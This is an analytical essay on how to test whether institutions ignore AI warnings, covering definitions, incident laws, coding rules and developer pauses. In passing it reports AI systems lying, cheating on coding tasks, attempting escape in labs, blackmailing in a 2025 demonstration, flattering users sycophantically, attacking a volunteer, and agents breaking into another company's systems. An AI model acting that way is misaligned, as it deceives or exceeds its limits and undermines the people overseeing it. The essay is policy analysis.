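# How to test the claim that warnings about AI are ignored

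## What the claim says and what a test of it needs

Many writers on the dangers of advanced AI claim that companies and governments ignore warnings about it, or will ignore clearer ones when they come. Much strategy depends on whether they are right. For example, some people who want AI regulation expect that a frightening but survivable accident will win support for it, which is a serious mistake if institutions ignore such accidents. But few people who make the claim state it in a form that evidence could refute.

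Its best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of AI smarter than humans. Soares argued in 2022 that "warning shots", smaller accidents that warn of a larger one, would probably change little, given how governments behaved after COVID-19. In 2025 the two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page of the book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, they list AI systems that cheated on coding problems, lied, and, in laboratory settings, tried to escape their servers, and they call humanity's reaction "a collective shrug". By 2026 others who want the same halt had set out criteria for an effective warning shot and concluded that quite possibly no event will ever prompt an appropriate response.

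The claim also appears in the press. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that years of predictions from safety researchers failed to move governments to act. In The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a university student complains that the rush to embrace AI has "shunted aside" the warning in a 2023 statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, forecast no action "until the AI starts killing people", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*.

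### Terms

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's set of definitions, uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. The wider definition is better for testing the claim because many of the events people cite as ignored warnings hurt nobody.

A warning is an event or message that gave an institution reason to expect a more serious harm, judged by what people knew at the time. A letter from scientists can be a warning. A warning shot is a warning in the form of an actual event that does far less harm than the catastrophe it points to.

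These definitions don't depend on how anyone reacted, but other definitions wrongly include the reaction. The EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk "by increasing concern about future catastrophes". On that definition nobody can ignore a warning shot, because an event that raised no concern doesn't count as one. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* has a similar problem, because it counts a warning shot as "convincing" if more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom a commenter quotes under the post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". That fairly describes how people use the phrase, and it is a good reason to describe the event before looking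 at the reaction.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general AI models. An analysis of the state bill SB 53, written for the California Assembly, describes these companies as using an extraordinary amount of computing power.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and requires large frontier developers to publish one, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), lists the required contents: thresholds for judging whether a model could cause catastrophic risks, measures against those risks, security for unreleased models, and a procedure for critical safety incidents. Frameworks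 are useful to a tester because developers sometimes state in them in advance what they will do. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, commits the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches "critical" capability, until it has specified matching safeguards.

### Three readings of "ignored"

A test of the claim needs an addressee, meaning a named company, government body or funder that received the warning and could have acted on it. Saying that the addressee ignored the warning may mean that it did nothing, that it did only what it would have done without the warning, or that it acted but not enough.

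These need different evidence. A record of what the addressee did is enough to settle whether it did nothing. Showing that the warning didn't change its behavior requires a baseline, an estimate of what the addressee would have done in the same period without the warning. "Not enough" has no definite meaning until someone sets an adequacy threshold, the least risk reduction that counts as enough.

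An invented case shows how much the readings can differ. Suppose an AI company decides in January to put a stronger barrier around the network where it tests its models, and schedules the work for June. In March one of its models escapes the test network and emails a few hundred strangers. No one is harmed, newspapers cover the escape, and the company installs the barrier in June as planned. Escapes then fall from ten per thousand test runs to one. Before the March escape, outside experts had said that halving the escape rate would be adequate.

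Whether the company ignored the warning depends on what "ignored" means. If it means the company did nothing, the claim is false, because the company did act. If it means the company would have done the same without the warning, the claim is true, because it did only what it had already planned. If it means the company did not do enough, the claim is false, because escapes have fallen by 90%.

Now suppose there was no January plan, and the affair prompts the company to tighten a rule in April, which cuts escapes from ten to eight. This time the warning made a difference, but the result still fell short of what the experts had asked for. A headline writer could describe the warning as "ignored" in both cases.

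Published versions of the claim shift between the readings, sometimes within a paragraph. In *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an August 2026 essay, the writer reviews nine months of AI-related hacking incidents and concludes that nearly all of them "were ignored". Yet after one of these, a Chinese state group's use of Anthropic's Claude to automate most of a hacking campaign, Congress held a hearing, which the writer calls sleepy. A hearing is a response, so the complaint must be that it was not enough. The student in The Progressive also complains that the response was inadequate, naming two state measures, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as the nearest thing to an answer but faulting them for dealing with routine oversight when emergency powers are needed.

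Kahn and Forlini supply the clearest evidence against the "did nothing" reading, at least for the US government in 2026. After Anthropic presented a model with alarming hacking abilities in April, President Trump signed an executive order in June to harden federal networks against AI-powered attacks. That same week the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, which forced the company to switch them off for everyone until the controls were lifted two weeks later. These actions are compatible with the reporters' remark about years of unheeded predictions, because they came after a real model rather than an abstract prediction. But anyone who says today that Washington ignores warnings about AI must be relying on one of the other two readings.

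Scholars of war and intelligence draw finer distinctions between kinds of inaction. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, separate warnings that policymakers ignore from those they disbelieve or do not act on. An official who never opened a memo and one who read and believed it but had other priorities both count as cases where an institution failed to respond, though anyone hoping to fix the failure would want to know which had happened.

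### What a test must fix in advance

A version of the claim that evidence could refute settles the following before anyone looks at the outcome.

1. The warning: which event or message, on what date, pointing to what harm. Hindsight makes this harder than it sounds. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, reports from research on cases between Rwanda in 1994 and Crimea in 2014 that the literature tends to overestimate how many warnings anyone gave.
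2. The addressee. Yudkowsky and Soares write of "humanity" and Jensen of "we", and neither has a desk at which a warning could arrive. A congressional subcommittee does, and so does a company's board.
3. The response window, meaning the period after the warning within which an action counts. A developer can change a test procedure in days and a legislature may need years, so a single window will not suit both. With no window at all, "they have not responded" can always become "they have not responded yet".
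4. The action that counts. A response is an observable action by the addressee that bears on the risk the warning pointed to. A tester still has to say which actions qualify, and whether, for instance, a hearing does.
5. The baseline. Plans and budgets that predate the warning are the obvious place to start, as in the case of the January barrier.
6. The adequacy threshold, in units that somebody can check.

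If "ignored" means only that the addressee did nothing, a test needs no baseline or threshold. The other readings of the claim need both, and in practice most of the argument is about those readings.

Partial models for this kind of advance commitment exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes five severity levels for loss of control over AI, which three researchers at the think tank drew up so that policymakers would know when to intervene. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. The scale helps specify in advance what counts as a warning, but it can't be used to determine what a given government would have done without the warning, or how much action would be enough.

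OpenAI's framework goes further by tying a capability level to an action by a named company. But the company itself judges whether a model has reached that level, and OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether a model involved in its July 2026 security incident had reached it. A test therefore also needs a judge other than the party being warned.

### Two ways of escaping a test

Defenders of the claim can avoid refutation by calling every response inadequate. Yudkowsky and Soares write that gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in the laboratory, went on "largely unfettered" after COVID-19, though they grant in an endnote that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. They may well be right that this was too little. But if judges decide what counts as adequate only after seeing the response, they can count any measure short of a worldwide ban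 as a failure.

Their forecast is just as loose, because the outcomes it allows for cover most of what could happen. They write that they would not be surprised if people responded to a large and fairly unambiguous warning "minimally, unseriously, or in a way that ends up backfiring disastrously". On the same page they allow that politicians might use a minor AI catastrophe to get superintelligence banned, provided that people in government had prepared for it.

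Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related criticism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's technical theory of what AI systems will come to want "only ever explains data after the fact". A reader could reject this criticism and still think that Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast about institutions fits too many possible outcomes.

Yudkowsky and Soares have publicly called for a halt to frontier development, and someone who set that threshold beforehand can fairly call a disclosure law inadequate. But under that threshold, "institutions ignore warnings" means only that no government has stopped frontier AI development, which is true and which their opponents would readily grant.

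Critics of the claim can also protect their position by counting every statement as a response. They can point to the hearing, or to the 2023 statement on extinction, which the heads of the leading developers signed. An action that acknowledges a warning but constrains no one and changes no practice is a symbolic response. If symbolic responses count in full, hardly any warning that made the news has gone unanswered, and critics win the argument without learning anything about risk. Both sides can prevent this kind of evasion by committing to the qualifying action and the threshold before they know the result.

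### From past warnings to future ones

The claim has two versions, one about the past and one about the future. Records can settle whether institutions have ignored the AI warnings received so far. The prediction that they will ignore larger ones is disputed, even among people who agree about the past. Jensen's "until" implies that governments will act once people die, while Soares expects little change even from a serious accident. *Preparing for a warning shot* is closer to Jensen's view. It argues that governments are often reactive by design and that pauses or mandatory oversight may become open to discussion only after a concrete incident. A record of inaction after mild warnings is consistent with all of these views, so it cannot show which is right.

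Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest that people shrugged off the warning signs partly because they came "in the least worrying way possible", as rare behaviour in contrived laboratory settings. If the mildness of the signs explains this reaction, then the reaction is weak evidence of how people would respond to a severe event. They also argue that people become habituated, because each escape attempt is only slightly worse than the last and so none of them is news. If so, reactions to similar events should weaken with repetition, which a tester can check. The official reaction to the July 2026 incident is some evidence against this, because it followed months of comparable incidents that drew less notice.

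*Warning shots*, a 2026 post, raises a different objection, about evidence from outside AI. It argues that disasters such as Chernobyl and the September 11 attacks are the wrong comparison, because politicians could mostly wait for those and expect to survive, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them too. It considers nuclear weapons a better parallel, because governments understood their destructive potential before anyone had detonated one. The argument works only if politicians come to believe in the danger, and a commenter replies that most people form such beliefs from vivid experience and seldom from abstract prediction. Much of the test's purpose is to find out whether officials can be brought to believe a warning.

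Past responses are probably more informative than past silences. An addressee's difficult step after a mild warning is decent evidence that it would take one after a severe warning. An easy step is poor evidence that it would take a difficult one. The most informative record would be a series of warnings of differing severity to the same addressee. Responses that grew with the harm would support the hopeful forecast, while responses that stayed the same would support Soares's.

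## Which events count as warnings

Anyone counting ignored warnings must first decide which events are warnings. Regulators and database editors have defined AI incidents, but they wrote their definitions to trigger reports or to organize an archive, and those definitions leave out many of the events that people cite as ignored warnings.

### Incidents in law and in databases

The table compares the main definitions. The OECD is an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, and the AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require developers to report certain events to a government.

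| Definition | Near misses | Laboratory test results | Employees' written concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD "incident" | No | No | No |
| OECD "hazard" | Yes | Yes, if harm could plausibly follow | Not by themselves |
| AI Incident Database "incident" | Yes, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Usually not | No |
| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Not if the test was meant to elicit the deception | No, but some employees have a protected channel |
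| RAISE Act "critical safety incident" | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No, and the act creates no protected channel |
| EU AI Act "serious incident" | No | No | No |

The broadest category is the hazard, which OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines as an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Almost any news about AI can meet that standard. OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses AI to label press stories, and its labels are not official OECD views. In October 2026 it listed as a hazard a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers. It listed as an incident some Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian data centers, in which the AI systems were the target. When AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, one entry labeled this an incident because sites had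 gone offline, and another labeled it a hazard because nobody had reported a breach. The monitor holds about 18,600 entries, and a test that counted them all as warnings would mostly measure whether governments respond to news.

The AI Incident Database is stricter. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says that editors accept an "alleged harm or near harm event" if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. This definition is too narrow for a list of warnings, because a safeguard that barely worked can be a good reason to worry about the next failure.

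By default, the editors also exclude forecasts, failures that occur only in testing, and demonstrations of attacks that nobody has carried out. They may file these as "issues" instead. According to the AI Incident Database, research showing that small changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems was filed as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

Under SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, four kinds of event are reportable:

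- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

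Only the deception clause can apply before anyone gets hurt. It exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so scheming in a test for scheming doesn't trigger a report, though the same conduct during ordinary internal work might. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so this clause seems to be the only one that could have covered the break-in.

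The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four categories. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a "reasonable belief" that it has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery.

Under the EU AI Act, an event counts as a serious incident only if it leads to actual harm. The definition, quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss doesn't qualify by itself, but according to the law firm act legal's guide *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report near-miss data when it forms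 a pattern connected to a serious incident. Other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

Laboratory results and employees' concerns can reach officials without counting as incidents. Large developers must send California and New York a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California's SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align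 More Closely with California Law* notes.

Reports made through these channels would be well suited to a test, since each has a date and a known recipient. But outsiders will see little of them, because both states exempt incident reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) provides a better starting point for a list of warnings. It describes a progression from a hazard (a flaw in a system) to a situation (the flaw meets the outside world), and then to a near miss or a harm event. A warning can arise at any of these stages, but not every harm event is a warning. A self-driving car that scrapes a parked van has caused harm, but the accident is a warning only if something about it gives people reason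 to expect more serious harm.

### Definitions that depend on the reaction

Some definitions of a warning shot, like the EA Forum's, require a reaction to the event, so an ignored event can't qualify. Another proposal counts an event only if it changes the minds of half of the people who are now skeptical of the danger. Under that definition, an AI system could seize control of a data center in full public view, and the event would not count if most skeptics remained skeptical.

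A critic of the proposal objected that COVID-19 would probably fail the same test as a warning about pandemics. The proposal's author agreed that smaller events, which convince perhaps 10% of skeptics, were worth considering, and that a series of minor events could persuade people as well as one large one. A lower threshold would include more events, but the test would still be circular, because an event that convinced only 2% of skeptics would not count as a warning even though it would be some of the best evidence that people ignore warnings.

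In 2026, supporters of a halt to AI development listed eight criteria that an event must meet to prompt an effective response. The list is useful as a theory of which events will move people, but it can't be used to choose the events for a test, because several criteria describe the audience.

| Criterion | What it describes | What a tester can record without looking at the reaction |
|---|---|---|
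| Likely | A forecast about the event | Nothing, once the event has happened |
| Timely | The event, relative to the last chance to act | The date |
| Sudden | The event | How many hours or weeks it lasted |
| Visceral | The reaction | Deaths, injuries, services cut off |
| Unexpected | What the audience believed beforehand | Forecasts published before the event |
| Attributed to AI | The reaction | What investigators had established by then |
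| Producing backlash | The reaction | Nothing, because this is part of the outcome |
| Response available | The state of policy before the event | Bills and plans that someone had already drafted |

An event is "visceral" if people notice it and it makes an impression on them, which even a severe event may not do. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without touching the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, drivers lined up for gasoline, and the White House got involved. A tester who counted only visceral events would include the American case and exclude the Ukrainian one, which is the better candidate for an ignored warning.

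The attribution criterion has a similar problem, because it requires only that people believe AI caused the event, whether or not it did. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus would fail this criterion if nobody could trace the virus's origin. A test should depend on what the addressee was able to learn about the cause at the time.

### Hindsight

Someone who knows what happened next can misapply even a definition that leaves out the reaction. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the classic study of this problem, examines what American officials knew before Japan attacked Hawaii in December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, including one in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report exactly where ships lay in the harbor. After the attack, this looked like an unmistakable warning. But Tokyo was also asking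 about ships in other ports, and other evidence pointed to an attack on Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. Wohlstetter called the information that pointed to the real attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material "noise". In her account, officials had plenty of information but could not tell signals from noise until the attack.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). His participants read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn how the war ended. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or one of two kinds of stalemate. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account. People who were not told an ending put a British victory at about 34%, while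 people who were told the British had won put it at about 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were about 21% and 38%. Knowing the ending also changed which details people considered relevant, so an obscure cable can look like an obvious warning afterwards. In a further experiment, the bias persisted even when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending.

Coders should work only from documents that predate the outcome, and ideally they should not know the outcome, because telling them to disregard what happened later is not enough.

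Hindsight also affects which cases people study. People usually start from a disaster and look back, so they find only warnings that came true and failed to prevent it. Suppose a safety office receives 200 warnings in a year, acts on 150 and sets 50 aside. Two of the 50 are followed by the accidents they warned about. An investigator who starts from the accidents finds two warnings, both ignored, and may conclude that the office ignores all its warnings, when it ignored a quarter of them.

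The 150 warnings that the office acted on belong in the sample because they are the evidence against the claim. Some of them probably prevented accidents, and nobody holds an inquiry into an accident that didn't happen. The 48 false alarms among the other 50 warnings also belong in the sample. If nothing distinguished them from the two real warnings at the time, the office could have caught the two only by acting on all 50, and the disruption this would have caused bears on whether it was wrong to set them aside. The army in Hawaii had experienced some of this disruption in June 1940, when Washington put it on full alert against an attack that never came.

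A fair sample has to start from a list compiled without knowledge of the outcomes, such as every entry added to the AI Incident Database in a given month, or every safety evaluation a developer published in a given year. The tester also needs a rule for repeats. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. If 40 users report the same flaw and the developer does nothing, a careless tester would count 40 ignored warnings. Atherton and McGregor tell the database's editors to attach later reports of the same event, including lawsuits, to the original record, and a tester could do the same.

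### Ten incidents put through one set of rules

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies something close to a coding rule to real cases, to test whether written criteria would catch the incidents that deserve international attention. Its flowchart has three possible results: escalate, if countries need to coordinate; alert, if they should share information or offer help; and discard.

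An assessor first drops any incident that AI did not help cause, and any in a domain that existing law excludes entirely, as it may for military uses. The assessor escalates three kinds of incident immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a model's weights; and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other incidents, the assessor checks whether earlier ones share the same root cause, groups them if so, and scores the harm on a severity scale that runs up to Level 5, "catastrophic". The assessor escalates an incident if the harm is at Level 4 or above and spreads across borders, and considers separately whether permanent damage in one country affects others. A near miss that exposes a weakness in other systems leads to an alert. The assessor discards any incident that triggers none of these rules.

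Five of the ten incidents escalated. They were a hacking campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code, the mass production of sexualized fake images with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. One of the Russian operations planted propaganda where AI developers would collect it as training data. Two others of the ten incidents produced alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work.

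Three events were discarded. The first was an alleged ricin plot in India, where nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. The second was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets. In the third, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before that user carried out a school shooting.

The framework discards the OpenAI case because AI did not cause the shooting, which makes sense for a list of AI incidents. But OpenAI allegedly had specific information about a coming harm and did not pass it on. That is closer to an ignored warning than most of the cases that escalated, although the warning was about a person, not AI. Hindsight could also easily mislead here. Before judging OpenAI, a tester would need to know how many other users the company had flagged for similar conversations and how many of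 them went on to hurt anyone.

Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why current laws miss incidents. One is that the laws mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. A developer may see its model help someone work on a weapon but have no way to learn what that person did next. International health rules avoid this problem for a few diseases. For example, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The paper quotes SB 53's rule on stolen weights from the law's whistleblower section, where property damage is enough. But the definition for developers' own reports requires death or injury, so the gap is wider than the paper suggests.

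Another reason is that regulators assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and each one might look minor alone. To address this problem in banking, EU rules require banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

Some thresholds are too vague to apply, and others are very high. No developer has a measure of "serious harm to a person's health". California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear, but they would exclude a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users.

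Finally, the laws are written for discrete events, but some harms have no beginning or end. By OpenAI's figures, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, showed risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Treating this as an emergency would make the emergency permanent, but otherwise regulators would never see it. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which tolerate a normal level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. An abnormal change in the rate of harm would then be the trigger. That seems right for warnings too, because a sudden rise, unlike a steady level, has a date.

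Neither the fake images nor the psychological harm reached Level 4 in any single category when scored against the numerical descriptions in Gomez and colleagues' severity scale. Gomez and colleagues escalated both anyway after grouping the individual cases, and they cite regulators' responses as a sign that the harm was severe. They may well be right about the harm, but a test of whether regulators ignore warnings can't use regulators' responses to decide what was a warning.

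### A coding rule

A workable rule is to give coders only documents dated on or before the day the addressee received the information. The coders then use those documents to answer four questions.

1. What was the event or message, and when did this addressee learn of it? An event that reaches several addressees gets a separate entry for each.
2. What more serious harm did it point to, and how would that harm come about?
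3. Was AI's part in it confirmed, credibly reported or only suspected? Suspicion alone is not enough.
4. Would a competent reader of the file have raised their estimate of the harm named in answer 2? Two coders decide separately, and a third settles disagreements.

An entry that passes counts as a warning, but only events outside the laboratory can also count as warning shots. Coders later record, in separate columns, how the addressee reacted and whether the predicted harm occurred. The ricin plot fails the third question, but if evidence emerges that AI helped, coders open a new entry with the later date.

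Answers to the fourth question are the least reliable, because they depend on judgment and nobody can entirely forget what they have learned since. Testers should therefore publish how often their coders disagreed. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the rule.

**Deception in the laboratory.** Wei and Heim include in their list of dangers a 2025 demonstration that AI models were capable of blackmail and deception. The addressees are the developers of the models involved, from the day they learned of the results. The more serious harm is a model that deceives the people who run it in real use. AI's involvement is certain, but coders may well disagree on the fourth question, because the researchers created the situation and a model may behave differently elsewhere. It probably passes, since a developer who had assumed that its models would never blackmail anyone had a reason to reconsider.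 It is a warning but not a warning shot, and of the definitions in the first table, only the OECD's "hazard" would have included it.

By April 2026 there were reports of hospitalizations and deaths among chatbot users, in addition to the figures OpenAI had published in October 2025. A regulator's entry for those figures dates from their publication, and OpenAI's dates from when its staff first had them, which outsiders may be unable to establish. A single death can also qualify if the file contains credible evidence of the chatbot's part in it. The most important question here is which risk the event warns of. Such a death suggests that more vulnerable users will die, but it is weak evidence about whether humans will lose control of AI. It can therefore be a warning shot about the first risk, but anyone who cites it as an ignored warning of extinction has to explain how the two are connected.

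The hacking campaign is the easiest case. Anthropic detected the Chinese group's use of Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries, so AI's part was confirmed from the start. The campaign was evidence that more damaging attacks by less skilled groups could follow. Anthropic became an addressee when it detected the campaign, and Congress became one no later than the public disclosure in November 2025. The campaign was a warning shot for both, even though the hearing that followed was subdued. It would probably not have been reportable under SB 53, because it caused no known deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage.

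In October 2026, after AI models found flaws in PHP, governments and companies around the world hurried to install fixes, and some government websites went down during the updates. According to one OECD entry, dated October 22, nobody had yet reported a breach. The agencies that ran the affected websites were warned that attackers could use AI to find such flaws faster than anyone could repair them, and take over servers on a huge scale. The alarm therefore counts as a warning from the day the agencies heard it, whether or not the attacks came. If no attacks came, skeptics can call it a false alarm, and the people who installed the fixes can reply that their work prevented the attacks. One case can't settle that argument, but the entry stays in the sample either way, because a fair sample needs both false alarms and warnings that people heeded.

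## Which actions count as a response

The coding rule for warnings includes a column for what the addressee did. Four kinds of action leave traces that an outsider can check: a developer pauses or withdraws a model, a developer rewrites its safety framework, a government makes or enforces a law, or somebody spends money. These actions can take anywhere from a day to several years, and some are much easier to fake than others, so each kind needs its own evidence.

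Every entry needs both the day the addressee acted and the day outsiders could first have known about it, which can be months apart. In February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that its forthcoming model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release for almost a week of tests, which showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and then let it go ahead. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) retells the episode from later reporting by Bloomberg. A tester who looked for a response in March 2025 could easily have recorded none. The episode was also a false alarm that the company took seriously, and a search that starts from disasters would miss such cases.

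### Pauses and withdrawals

An action counts as a response here if a company stops, delays, restricts or withdraws a release, a training run or a live product. Companies announce most of these steps in blog posts and release notes, and a listed company may also have to disclose them to investors. Withdrawing a live product takes days. Delays to a release or a training run last weeks or months, and outsiders may hear of them late or never.

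A pause is real if the company was already running the activity it stopped, or had scheduled it, and if evidence besides the announcement confirms this. Coders should group a promise to pause under some future condition with the safety frameworks rather than with pauses.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is easy to verify, because anyone using the product could see the change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, over Thursday, April 24, and the next day. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The company's early assessment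 was that the changes together had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That was a quick response to a warning, but OpenAI had received an earlier warning about the same update. Before the launch, some of its expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, and OpenAI gave more weight to these results than to the testers' concerns, so it launched anyway. It later called this "the wrong call". A coder should therefore enter two warnings for one addressee, with a response to the second only. A single entry would have to be coded as either "ignored" or "heeded", and either label would describe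 only one of the two warnings.

On May 2, OpenAI also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. These were only pledges at the time, so coders should check later whether the company kept them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists, for September 28, 2026, OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. That decision fits the first pledge, but it came after the July 2026 break-in, so the pledge may have had little to do with it.

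Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in response to a warning from its own tests, when nothing had gone wrong outside the company. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tools had tested five million times. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. It gave access to a group of large technology and finance companies and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

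Willison (2026), an independent software developer, judged in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary. Amodei wrote in October that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches, a newsletter otherwise scathing about the company. The February date matters for coding because it means Anthropic began holding the model back about two months before the announcement.

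The restriction ended on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the company released two versions in June. Fable 5 had safeguards, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic did not design to be safe for general use, went at first to selected partners. The pause therefore ended roughly as the company had planned, and a coder has to judge whether the safeguards were good enough to justify ending it. In October Anthropic widened access again, with three tiers for security professionals who qualify. An entry for a pause needs an end date and the condition that the company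 set for ending it.

Anthropic's third pause is the strangest of these cases. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and he said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety*. He said no incident or specific concern had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

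The best evidence that the delay was real is a filing cited by the newsletter Tech Trenches. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. It still objects, fairly, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that products kept shipping, with new versions of Fable and Mythos on November 9. The filing also changes the dates in the entry. Anthropic had decided on the delay by October 26, so nothing that happened in November can have caused the original decision.

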